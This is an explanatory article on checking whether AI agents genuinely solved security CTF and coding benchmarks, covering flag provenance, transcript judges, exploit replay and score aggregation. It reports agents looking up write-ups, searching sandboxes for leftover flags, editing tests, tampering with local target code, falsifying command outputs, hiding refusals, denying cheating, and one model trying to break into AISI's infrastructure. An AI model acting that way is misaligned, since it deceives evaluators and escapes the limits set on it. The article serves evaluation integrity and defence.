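The agent first carries out an exploit at step 4, and the flag first appears in the environment's output at step 5, so the run is a genuine solve. The placeholder in step 1 doesn't count as an appearance of the flag.

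Small changes to the run show where the rules are strict and where they are generous.

| Change to the run | Label |
|---|---|
| The folder holds an earlier agent's note with the flag, and the agent submits it | Undemonstrated exploit |
| The agent reads the note, then carries out steps 2 to 6 anyway | Undemonstrated exploit |
| The folder holds an earlier agent's attack script, and the agent runs it | Probably a genuine solve |
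| The agent reads a published solution that omits the flag, then repeats the attack | Genuine solve |
| The agent submits the flag from memory without contacting the site | Agent reasoning, then recalled |

In the second case, the agent exploited the flaw but loses credit because it had already seen the flag. In the third and fourth, it gets full credit for someone else's method. Under the rules, credit depends on whether an attack came before the flag, regardless of the attack's origin. An evaluator worried about leftover scripts should also check when each attack script first appeared in the sandbox and whether this agent wrote it.

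The judge has no reference solution either. It decides what counts as exploitation from how far the agent got through the phases, so a "genuine solve" may use a flaw that the challenge's author never intended. If the library's administration page had no password and the agent used it to get in, a judge could well accept that as an exploit.

### How 1,056 flags were obtained

Milner and colleagues applied the method to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from Cybench, Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF and CTFTiny. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each attempt had a budget of $3. Two judges, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately labelled every attempt. The main results use Opus's labels.

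| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derivation confirmed by a person | 115 | 10.9% |
| Direct exposure in the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recall or external lookup | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues call the flags in the last three rows, 16.2% of the total, unsupported. Direct exposure accounted for 151 of these flags, and recall and lookup together accounted for 17. An evaluator who only blocked the web and checked for memorised flags would have dealt with just those 17.

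The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench, which was also the benchmark where agents recovered the fewest flags.

When only flags from executed attacks counted, each model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. These figures appear to be percentage points, because the 286 flags removed equal about 20% of the roughly 1,400 attempts but 27% of the flags that agents had recovered.

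That rule is too strict for some challenges, because it gives no credit for the 115 derivations. In the reverse-engineering challenge rev-76, all six models worked out the flag without executing an attack, and people confirmed the reasoning every time. If the challenge is meant to test whether an agent can understand a program, an agent that works out the flag by reading the program has shown that skill. If derivations were credited, the average drop would be about 12 points.

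The stricter scores also changed the ranking of the six models. The correlation between their order before and after was 0.60, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on Hack The Box. With so few models, a few swaps between models with similar scores can produce a low correlation, and scores on Hack The Box had little room to differ because the typical model recovered 87% of the flags.

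The size of the drop depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. The benchmark explained about 17 times as much of the variation between runs as chance would, while the model explained no more than chance would. The benchmarks offered different opportunities, and all six models took them at similar rates, so the results don't separate honest models from dishonest ones.

Milner and colleagues describe two unsupported runs in detail. In both, the environment was broken and the challenge couldn't be solved as intended. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program but couldn't reach the host, and eventually called the challenge well known and produced the flag from its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target of a Cybench web challenge, so it found the organisers' public write-up and took the flag from there. A readiness check would have voided both runs before the agent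 started, so neither success would have counted toward the score.

### How reliable the labels are

The judge can be wrong because it infers which action was the exploit. Security researchers independently re-judged 92 of the runs without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated exploits. The second figure is based on few cases, either 15 or 30 judging from the two percentages.

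If those error rates held across the study, the judge would have counted about 50 attacks that didn't happen and missed about 20 that did. The true share of flags from executed attacks would then be about 70% instead of 73%, which hardly changes the result. These errors matter more for an individual run, so an evaluator should have a person read the transcript before striking a success from a model's record.

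Milner and colleagues also report an average score of 98.3 out of 100 for how well the labels fit the transcripts. Those scores came from models in the same model families as the judges, so they are weaker evidence than the human review.

A simpler method, which would save a lot of money, is to locate the command that first displayed the flag and classify it by keywords. In a test, this method raised the alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of those that followed an attack, so it is nearly useless for telling them apart. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found, was 0.28 out of 1. The same command can appear in both kinds of case. For instance, an agent may print the readable text in a program as the last step of a careful analysis, or as the first thing it tries on a program whose author forgot to hide the flag.

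Summaries of whole runs did little better. Given a random pair of runs, one supported and one unsupported, the best single feature would rank them correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agents wrote a script to solve the challenge in 35.7% of the runs with an executed attack and 12.2% of the unsupported runs. But many genuine solves involved no script, so the absence of one can't establish whether a particular solve was genuine.

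### Exposed by an earlier run or by the author

Direct exposure is the most important category for studying leftover state, but also the least specific. CTF-ABACUS gives this label both to a flag that an earlier agent left in a shared folder and to a flag that the challenge's author never protected. Fixing the first problem requires a better reset, while fixing the second requires changing the challenge so that the flag is protected.

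Milner and colleagues compare models on the same challenge and call the pattern of labels across models a challenge signature. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 46.4% had only executed-attack labels, 13.3% had no such labels, and 40.3% had a mix. Counting the derivations as support too reduces the share of challenges with no support to 5.1%, but 33.2% are still mixed.

Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. These probably had a fault in the image, because every run starts from the same image. Challenges that exposed the flag to only some models are harder to interpret. An earlier run may have left the flag behind for some agents and not for others, but it is just as possible that the flag was in the same badly chosen place every time and only three of the six agents looked there.

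An evaluator can trace where a flag came from by starting a new copy of the environment and looking where the agent found it. If the flag is there before any agent has run, it came from the build or the harness's own setup. If it isn't, the evaluator can then check what ran before the suspicious run. Per-run flags make this unnecessary in many cases, but the study used benchmarks with fixed flags, so the flags can't be used to sort the 151 exposures by source after the fact.

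Milner and colleagues also acknowledge that in a trivial challenge, a genuine exploit can look like a shortcut, and sometimes a human reviewer can't tell which it is. For example, if the whole task is to notice a flag hidden in a picture file, then reading the file is the intended attack.

### Following a shortcut forward

CTF-ABACUS works backwards from the flag. HackDetect, which Shao and colleagues used to audit 15 agent benchmarks, works forwards from what the benchmark exposed to how the agent used it and how the grader credited the result.

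For each run, HackDetect keeps a description of the task and its rules, the transcript, the file or answer that the agent submitted, and the grader's output. A filter selects suspicious events, such as an agent reading a private folder, and is meant to select too many. A judge model then examines each event separately. It can open the saved records but can't run commands or use the network. It must cite the exact place in the records that supports each claim, and a program rejects the finding if the cited event or line doesn't exist.

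If an agent in the library challenge opens a leftover note and ignores the outdated flag in it, HackDetect records only an exposure. If the agent instead submits the outdated flag and the grader rejects it, the agent has used the exposure, but the score isn't misleading.

Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect with human labels on 53 runs from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions. According to the human labels, the agent copied from the source paper in 38 of the runs. HackDetect detected 29 of these, a recall of 0.76. It also wrongly labeled two runs as copying when the agent had worked out the answer itself, so its precision was 29 out of 31, or 0.94. On a set of 21 machine-learning runs, it matched every human label, including those for runs in which the agent read a hidden file without using it.

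Given that balance, its positive findings are fairly reliable and its totals are probably too low. However, none of the benchmarks tested CTFs, and security tasks are harder to judge because much legitimate behaviour looks like misconduct.

The judge only decides whether the shortcut earned credit. HackDetect leaves the calculation of the Mislead gap to a separate program.

### Reviewers that know the intended solution

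*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (CAISI, 2025) reports that CAISI's reviewer models kept raising false alarms on CTF challenges because challenge authors hide flags in so many different ways. The models became much more reliable once they had the write-ups and solution files that come with the benchmark. With those, a reviewer can check whether the agent took the intended route, which CTF-ABACUS can't do.

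CAISI has several reviewer models score each transcript and combines their scores. Disagreements between the reviewers show where the instructions are unclear. At first the reviewers flagged far too much, including every internet search, so the developers refined the instructions as people checked the results. They added examples of what to flag and what not to flag. They also told the reviewers whether the run had succeeded, because the models had difficulty determining this from the transcript. Reviewers cite message numbers so that people can find the evidence quickly.

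CAISI reports that on Cybench this system found four runs in which agents solved a challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. The system found none by nine other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest agents search more readily.

The four runs weren't clear violations, because the prompt hadn't forbidden what the agents did. CAISI has since added explicit rules to its prompts and limited internet access in its cyber evaluations to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. Clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

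### Why the reported rates differ so much

Audits of Cybench have produced wildly different figures.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Runs solved with a flag or walkthrough from the internet, as a share of all runs | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and others | Successful runs that used public write-ups or overwrote tests | 16 of 464 (3.4%) |
| Milner and colleagues | Recovered flags with neither an executed attack nor a confirmed derivation | 31.0% |
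| Kouremetis and others | Successful runs with any sign of cheating, when agents had web search and no rule against it | 78 of 210 (37.1%) |

The count of 16 in 464 comes from *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026), as restated by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues in *Every Model Cheats* (2026). In their own study, they ran each of 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. The first prompt didn't mention cheating, and the agents had a web search tool.

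Newer models, easier web access and different definitions of cheating each explain part of the gap between 0.3% and 37.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues flag a search by its wording, for instance if it combines the competition's name with "writeup". They also flag agents that look for the flag in their own sandbox. A pass with one of these signs counts as cheated even if the agent found nothing and then solved the challenge properly.

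Results under their second prompt suggest that this often happened. That prompt told agents not to search for the solution or read the flag from the infrastructure. For the 21 models with valid results under both prompts, the number of passes went from 205 to 204, but the number without any sign of cheating rose from 130 to 174. GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes out of ten to nine out of eleven. Kouremetis and colleagues describe its first score as inflated fivefold. Its results under the second prompt suggest that it could solve about nine of the challenges but looked up answers when nothing discouraged it.

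Each model tried each challenge once per prompt. The study treats differences of up to four challenges as possibly due to chance, but GPT-5.4's difference was seven. The same caution applies to the 20-point drop in the CTF-ABACUS study. A success removed as unsupported is not evidence of the skill, but the agent might still have succeeded without the shortcut. Finding out requires another run with the shortcut closed.

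Under a third prompt, which threatened automatic failure, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11. Web lookups became much rarer, but runs in which the agent probed its own environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Seven models started doing this only under the third prompt. Instructions therefore seem least effective at stopping agents from exploiting leftover state, so a clean sandbox is still necessary.

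For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), a model monitored runs on AISI's own cyber tasks and flagged any attempt, successful or not, to go outside the task's scope or break its rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other models had about as many runs, the differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance.

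Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the evaluation software. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. It also manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, so the 7.8% to 14.1% rates of attempted cheating can't be subtracted from any model's score.

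The most persistent attempt again occurred in an evaluation that was misconfigured so that no agent could solve it. One model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but it is another reason to stop a run when the target isn't working, because an agent with no legitimate route to the flag can only try illegitimate ones.

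### Reading the failures

Most of these audits focus on successful runs. Failed runs deserve the same attention, because a failure may be unrelated to the agent's ability. In 2025 AISI examined 6,390 transcripts of nine unnamed models attempting 71 CTF tasks ten times each.

One model, labelled B4, had refused to take part in at least 30% of its runs. The refusals were hard to notice because B4 entered them in the tool for submitting flags. Each time it submitted an apology instead of a flag, the harness recorded a wrong answer and prompted it to continue. B4 called the tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The environment, harness and grader had all worked, so the refused runs weren't void in the usual sense, but they gave no evidence of B4's ability. AISI concluded that it couldn't make claims about tasks the model hadn't attempted.

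Transcript length was the clue, because about 30% of B4's transcripts stood out on a chart at some 800 messages long. Three other models also gave up, by asking for help, declaring the task impossible, or writing long summaries instead of commands. An evaluator can find such cases by counting messages and commands before paying for a judge. Message counts can also expose false successes, since a run that succeeds after a single message would suggest a lucky guess or a broken grader. AISI found no such runs.

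The closer examination of the messages covered only ten unsolved and ten solved tasks. A model classified the agents' comments one at a time, without seeing the commands, and AISI accepted those classifications without validating them.

Kouremetis and colleagues found a similar problem in one batch. Under the second prompt, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 runs within six messages and issued no commands in 13 of them. They left the batch out of the analysis, whereas a plain score would have made the model look very weak at hacking.

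### What a transcript leaves out

A judge can only assess what the harness recorded. If an agent runs a script it wrote, the transcript may show one command and one line of output while the script sends a thousand requests to the target. A background program may finish after the harness has stopped recording its output. Harnesses also shorten long outputs. If the flag first appeared in the part that was cut, a search of the transcript will find it only at a later point, or only in the agent's reasoning, and CTF-ABACUS would then look for the explanation in the wrong place. Milner and colleagues suggest adding records of what the tools accessed and retrieved.

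Agents can also falsify records. Redwood Research examined transcripts of the OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board, and found that over 7% contained command outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications it saw were easy to notice, but an agent that did this well could fabricate a transcript that looks exactly like a genuine solve. A second record that the agent can't reach would guard against this. For the library challenge, the harness could log traffic between the sandbox and the site from outside both. If the transcript shows a query-code search at step 4, that log should show the same request at the same time.

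Judges make mistakes even with a full record. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two models could spot runs in which the agent had access to the answer. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the runs that human reviewers identified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42%. The reported scores imply that about 40% of GPT-5.4's detections were correct, and about 60% of Sonnet's. Combining the two models' detections raised the share found to only 75%. The human reviewers could see the models' judgments as they graded, which may have inflated the agreement.

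The judges did worst on security. They wrongly flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, where the task is to reach things that are supposed to be off limits. In one run they flagged, Claude Opus 4.6 used an application's secret key without looking for it anywhere. It had apparently memorised the key, which is public. Mohl and colleagues couldn't decide whether that was a flaw in the benchmark or ordinary expertise, and human penetration testers also know default keys by heart.

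Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and most of the 6,390 transcripts in AISI's study were longer than that. To catch what the judge missed, Kouremetis's team added a keyword search, had the judge reassess each match in context, and sent the remaining disagreements to a person. The CTF-ABACUS experiment shows that keywords are a poor way to reach a verdict, but they are quite good for finding relevant steps in a long transcript.

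An agent's own account of how it got a flag is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they didn't consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time, though some of this may be misunderstanding of the rules. The reasoning that models write as they work wasn't dependable either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, because it decides for itself when to reason in writing, and that in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised. In other cases, a model's reasoning raised the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then went ahead. Reasoning like that can take a reviewer straight to the step in question, but its absence isn't grounds for clearing a run.

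## Repeating the exploit on a fresh target

An evaluator who doubts a transcript can replay the agent's finished exploit. The harness runs the exploit on a newly built target, without the agent. If it returns a flag created after the agent wrote the exploit, the exploit works, even if the transcript is incomplete.

### The replay procedure

Suppose an agent captured the library flag with a script called `solve.py`, which sends two requests to the site's search box and prints the contents of `staff_notes`. The replay has six steps:

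1. When the run ends, the harness saves `solve.py`, any files it reads, and a list of the software the agent installed. It records a hash of each file so that nobody can improve the exploit afterwards.
2. The harness builds a new target from the original image and gives it a new per-run flag.
3. It starts a new sandbox, copies in the saved files, installs the listed software, and then cuts every connection except the one to the new target. The agent's notes and shell history stay behind.
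4. It runs `solve.py` with a time limit and records the output.
5. It searches the output for the new flag, the flag from the original run, and the other flags on the grader's list.
6. It runs the author's reference solution on another new copy of the target, to confirm that the target works.

Human competitions also use hashes to keep entrants from changing an exploit after submitting a flag. Google's kernelCTF pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel. A researcher who attacks an unpatched flaw submits the captured flag with a hash of the exploit and must later send that exact file.

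The target in step 2 must not come from the agent's sandbox. On Cybench and CVE-Bench, CAISI found agents removing protections from their local copy of the target's source code, presumably to weaken the real server. This never worked, because the server ran its own copy. It would have worked against a grader that rebuilt the target from the agent's files.

### Reading the result

If the output contains the new flag, the exploit works from a clean start. One success is enough, because nobody can guess a flag of this length. The exploit can't have relied on a flag in an old note, an earlier agent's administrator account or a back door left open on the old server, since the new environment has none of these.

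The new target still has any faults from the original image or setup, such as a public folder that receives a copy of every flag. To detect a script that relies on one, the evaluator can run it on another copy of the site with the search box repaired. A script that still returns the flag there isn't using the intended flaw.

If the output contains the original run's flag, the script has probably stored it. The agent may still have first obtained the flag by attacking the site by hand, then written a script that only prints it, in which case the evaluator should replay the agent's commands instead. The old flag may also appear because the new target contains a copy of it, but then the reference solution will probably return it too.

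An empty result has more possible causes, and the evaluator can separate most of them with further tests.

| Why the replay found no flag | What further tests show |
|---|---|
| The new target is broken | The reference solution fails too |
| A file or program is missing from the new sandbox | The script stops with an error before it contacts the site |
| The exploit is unreliable | Some of several replays succeed |
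| The script needs something the agent set up earlier in its run | The script fails, but the agent's full sequence of commands succeeds |
| The attack needed leftover state | The reference solution works, but the full sequence keeps failing |

For instance, `solve.py` might log in to an administrator account called `helper` and read the flag. If the agent created that account through the search box an hour earlier, replaying all its commands will create the account again and the attack will succeed. If a previous agent left the account behind, replaying this agent's commands won't create it, so the login will fail on every new target.

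### Running a submission on two builds

Some benchmarks already repeat the attack because they grade a file that the agent submits. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a vulnerability and the unpatched code, and must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw.

The grader runs this input on two builds of the program, one from just before the repair and one from just after. Both builds contain sanitizers, checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds only if the input causes a sanitizer crash in the old build but not in the repaired one. Wang and colleagues also ran the known proof of concept for each vulnerability on both builds before accepting the task.

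The repaired build also gives some protection against leftover state. If a full disk or damaged file made the program crash on any input, both builds would probably crash, and the agent would get no credit.

The check can still reject an input that triggers the intended flaw in the old build. The same input may trigger a different flaw in the repaired build, or the official repair may be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues examined inputs that still crashed repaired or current versions, they found 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities and at least 17 inadequate repairs. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, attributes some remaining failures to crash reports that don't match, inputs that trigger another flaw, and descriptions that disagree with the repair. It argues that the difference between 90% and 95% on CyberGym may therefore mean little. The company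 has built an internal benchmark of its own and doesn't report how many of these failures it found. But several developers now claim scores above 90%, so even a few wrong verdicts could affect their ranking.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses a different repaired build, made with the agent's own repair. Agents must find a vulnerability, trigger it and repair it. The grader first checks that the agent's input crashes the original program. It then applies the agent's repair, checks that the same input no longer causes a crash, and runs the project's tests, which the agent can't edit. An agent that passes these checks succeeds, whichever vulnerability it found.

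The grader also runs the historical proof of concept on the agent's repaired program, but only for analysis. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9% of 920 tasks, and on 22.2% of all tasks its repair also stopped the historical crash. In the other two-thirds or so of its successes, it had mostly found and repaired a different flaw. CyberGym would reject an input that triggers a different flaw if that input still crashed the official repaired build. Both rules are reasonable, but the resulting scores measure different skills.

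In CyberGym-E2E, the agent supplies both the input and the repair, so it can pass with a weak repair that blocks its own input. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of repairs added a check at the point of the crash and left the underlying defect in place. The historical proof of concept exposes such a repair only if it reaches the same defect by another route.

Causing a crash is also much easier than taking control of a program. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gives agents a vulnerable program and a repaired version, both without source code. It tests separately whether agents can crash the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, and whether they can capture a flag. The strongest agent found the intended vulnerability in 88% of tasks but exploited it in only 20%.

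### Graders that restore what the agent can change

*ExploitBench*, which measures attacks on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, lets agents edit and rebuild the engine while they experiment. When an agent submits an exploit, the grader runs it on separate, untouched builds. It runs each exploit twelve times, three for each combination of two engine versions and two configurations. The grader creates a new working folder for each submission and deletes it afterwards.

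Coding benchmarks apply the same principle to tests. For each task, SWE-bench builds a container with the project as it was before the repair. The main evidence of success is that previously failing tests pass after the agent's changes. An agent could try to pass by rewriting those tests, so the grader restores the test files before running them.

CAISI found five models editing the tests on SWE-bench Verified. o4-mini did it most often, eight times across 498 tasks, but none of the edits helped. It also passed five tasks by changing the program to satisfy the restored tests without properly fixing the bug. In one, it disabled the failing check. Restoring the tests ensures that the grader runs the right ones, but an agent can still exploit gaps in their coverage.

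### CTF-Dojo and the flag as a filter for training data

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models only on transcripts in which the agent captured the flag. Two models produced 1,006 such transcripts, covering 274 of CTF-Dojo's 658 containerized challenges. The researchers kept at most two per challenge and set a length limit, which left 486.

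The researchers call these transcripts execution-verified, which is accurate in the sense that the agent ran its commands in a working environment and ended with the right flag. But the acceptance rule doesn't require the agent's exploit to capture a second flag on a new target. Some challenges generate their flag at startup, and for these the researchers used a new flag in each attempt. Others have a fixed flag, so a transcript in which the model output a memorized flag could meet the rule. The limit of two transcripts per challenge keeps easy challenges from dominating the data, but it doesn't remove transcripts with memorized flags.

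A false success may do more harm in training data than in a score. One wrong result among 486 changes an average by about 0.2 percentage points, but a model trained on the transcript may learn to look for a stored answer. Replaying 486 exploits would probably take little compute compared with generating them.

### How many failed replays count as evidence

Some genuine exploits work only part of the time. *ExploitGym* gives two reasons for this in the Linux kernel. Other programs constantly change the memory that an attacker needs to arrange, and many flaws depend on two operations happening in the right order, which the attacker can't fully control.

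If an exploit works with probability $p$ and the replays are independent, the probability that all of $n$ replays fail is

$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1-p)^n$$

An exploit that works 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing a single replay, so one failure is weak evidence that the exploit doesn't work. The chance of it failing ten replays in a row is $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%.

| Exploit's true reliability | Chance that one replay fails | Chance that ten replays all fail | Replays needed to bring that chance below 5% |
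|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 30% | 70% | 2.8% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 20% | About one in ten million | 2 |

An exploit that fails ten replays in a row could still plausibly work up to about 26% of the time, the rate at which ten straight failures would have a 5% chance. Each replay also needs its own new target, because a crash on a shared target could make several replays fail.

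Competitions set a minimum reliability instead. Google pays a $10,000 bonus for some kernelCTF exploits that work in at least 90% of automated runs, or 70% on a version of the kernel that randomises memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud* reports a minimum of 80% and a five-minute time limit for v8CTF, a similar competition for Chrome's JavaScript engine.

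A minimum success rate is hard to enforce with few replays. An exploit with a true success rate of 90% will succeed fewer than nine times in about a quarter of ten-run tests. Google allows a reasonable number of further runs.

ExploitBench credits a capability only if the exploit demonstrates it in all three rounds. An exploit that is 90% reliable in each round passes 73% of the time, and one that is 30% reliable passes 2.7% of the time. The benchmark's designers accept that this gives too little credit to unreliable exploits. But agents can submit as often as they like, and a capability stays credited once they have demonstrated it. If an agent submits the 30% exploit 20 times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 42%. The number of attempts allowed can therefore matter as much as how strictly each one is tested.

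The evaluator has to decide in advance whether a CTF score should reflect reliability. One success in ten replays is enough to confirm that the agent can break into the library site. To measure how useful the attack would be, the evaluator should run all ten replays and report how many succeeded, leaving out the original run. Including it would raise the estimate, because evaluators only replay exploits that worked the first time.

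### Attacks that have no finished script

Agents often attack one command at a time, choosing the next after reading the output, so there may be no script to replay. An evaluator can require a standalone exploit, as CyberGym and ExploitBench do, but this adds a programming task to the challenge. An agent that captured the flag interactively but then wrote a standalone exploit that didn't work would fail.

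The alternative is to replay the recorded commands. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes an evaluation that does this for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In the exploit tasks, an agent tries to drain money from vulnerable contracts on a private test chain. The harness then sets up the contracts on a clean chain and replays the agent's transactions in order. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the grader looks for changes recorded on the chain, such as in an account's balance.

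The method suits a blockchain because its state depends almost entirely on its starting point and the transactions that followed. Timing is an exception, and OpenAI excludes attacks that need precise timing. The harness also restricts unsafe commands sent to the chain. Test chains usually let developers change balances directly, and a recorded command that did this would work equally well on both chains.

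Recorded commands are harder to reuse on the library site. If the server gives each visitor a random session token, the new server won't accept the recorded one, so the harness has to replace it with the token the new server supplies. An agent that works out the flag one character at a time, as in a time-based SQL injection, chooses each request based on the last response. Its recorded requests match the old flag, so an engineer has to turn them into a loop that responds to the new server's answers. The engineer should use only values and methods already in the transcript, or the replay will test their skill as well as the agent's.

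Longer attacks fail more often when replayed. If an attack has 40 steps and each works 98% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in only 45% of replays. The evaluator can save a checkpoint partway through, as Li and colleagues did with unfinished coding tasks, and test the remaining steps from there. This test confirms only the steps after the checkpoint, and the checkpoint itself may contain leftover state.

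Some targets respond a little differently each time. In the Nevan study, an agent persuaded language models to reveal a flag. If the evaluator resends the agent's messages, the models may give different replies that the agent's later messages no longer fit. The evaluator can replay each conversation several times and report how often it works, or let the agent attack a new copy of the target, which would be a new run rather than a replay.

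### Whether the agent discovered the exploit

A replay shows that an exploit works, but not that the agent discovered it, because a copied or remembered method would also pass. Per-run flags have the same limitation.

To generate training transcripts, Zhuo and colleagues gave models published solutions to 150 of CTF-Dojo's challenges as hints, with the flags removed. The hints raised success rates by up to 64% in relative terms. The researchers then deleted the hints from the transcripts so that the examples would resemble independent work. An evaluator who replayed one of those exploits would find that it works, but couldn't tell from the transcript where the method came from.

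A list of the files in the sandbox at the start of the run shows whether the script was already there, and a log of network traffic shows whether the agent downloaded it. A full transcript may also show how the agent developed the exploit through failed attempts and corrections. A run deserves a closer look if the agent writes a long, correct attack in one step without first examining the target.

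ExploitGym uses AI judges to check whether the agent copied a public exploit or attacked a different flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes. Most of the other 90 exploits would presumably work on a fresh target too, since it would have the same flaws. On 58 successful attacks that humans also reviewed, one judge agreed with the reviewers on all 58 and the other on 56.

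Replaying an exploit on a repaired build can identify some attacks on the wrong flaw without needing a judge. This works well for the library site, where the repair changes one line of the search code. It is less conclusive for compiled programs, because a repair can move other code to new memory addresses. An exploit may then fail on the repaired build because the flaw is gone, or only because the addresses changed.

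An agent that recalls an exploit from training leaves no download or leftover file to find. Evaluators can look for recall by comparing results on vulnerabilities that became public before and after the model's training data ends. Shi and colleagues found almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 19.4% of the older vulnerabilities and 18.8% of the newer ones. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but it is too large to rule out a real effect of memorisation. The comparison also can't show whether the agent remembered the exploit in any particular run.

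## From the records of runs to the published score

After the checks on the flag and the transcript, every run has a verdict. A script then collects the verdicts and computes the score, and it can get the score wrong even if every verdict is right. It may include an old verdict, miss a new one, or count the same run twice.

The documentation for Inspect, an open-source harness from AISI, covers this stage in unusual detail. Inspect runs a batch of challenges as one job and writes a log file with the transcript and verdict of each run.

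### Old results in a new total

By default, Inspect saves the logs of all jobs in one folder. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a common workflow of running several evaluations and then listing the folder's logs for analysis. The listing function described in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* also searches subfolders by default. If last month's logs are still there, a script that averages everything it finds will include them. For example, if last month's agent solved 10 of 40 runs and this month's agent solved 18 of 40, the script would report 28 out of 80, or 35%, instead of the new agent's 45%.

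When an engineer retries an interrupted job, Inspect writes a second log file, reuses the runs that the first attempt completed, and leaves the first file in place. A script that reads both files may count the reused runs twice.

Saving each evaluation in a separate folder prevents most of these errors. Evaluation software from the AI company Prime Intellect saves each evaluation's configuration and transcripts in a folder with a unique identifier. Inspect's command for running several jobs as a set rejects, by default, a folder that contains unrelated logs. UK AISI's *inspect eval-set* lists an option that turns this check off, but evaluators should leave the check on.

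There seems to be no public case of a stale result file changing a published CTF score. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders rarely see the files behind a score.

### Resumed jobs

When Inspect resumes a job, it must match the completed runs to the challenges in the new attempt. If the challenges have no identifiers, Inspect numbers them in order. Shuffling the list then changes which challenge each number refers to, so the library challenge could receive the verdict of a cryptography challenge. Inspect won't reuse runs if someone shuffled the list with Inspect's own function, but it can't detect shuffling done another way.

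The software may also change between the two attempts. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists 14 versions of Inspect between 16 September and 6 October 2026. One of them fixed two graders that had given a perfect score whenever removing formatting left the expected answer empty. If a job started before an update like this and resumed after it, the final score would combine results graded under two rules.

Another of these versions changed Inspect so that, when an evaluator adds challenges to a set, it keeps the earlier results and runs only the new challenges. This saves money, but the total may combine runs from different months and different versions of the harness.

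Resuming a run can also bring back leftover state. Inspect can save checkpoints during a run and continue from the latest one after an interruption. UK AISI has fixed a fault that could leave newer files from the interrupted attempt among the restored ones, and another that made a resumed job use the sandbox named in the old log instead of the task's current one. Before a third fix, Inspect continued runs that an evaluator had declared invalid from their last checkpoint. If the evaluator had rejected a run because of a leftover note in the sandbox, the checkpoint could have restored the note. Inspect now starts these runs from the beginning. The changelog entries for these fixes don't list any affected published scores.

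### Who gets a second attempt

Retrying can bias a score even if nothing is stale. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its runs and the evaluator repeats only the failures, once each. The expected score is then $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%. Inspect's retry command avoids this by repeating runs that ended in an error, not runs where the agent answered wrongly.

Rerunning runs that end in an error leaves the score unbiased only if the errors are unrelated to how the agent was doing. Suppose 30% of runs succeed, 60% fail and 10% crash, and the harness repeats each crashed run until it gets a verdict. The expected score is $30/90$, or 33%. If every crashed run would have failed, the correct score is 30%. If the runs crashed because a successful attack crashes the grader, as Bulanek reported for CVE-Bench, the correct score is 40%. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns about this kind of bias and recommends checking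 whether the results of repeated runs differ significantly from the rest. Inspect keeps the original error messages, so an evaluator can make this comparison.

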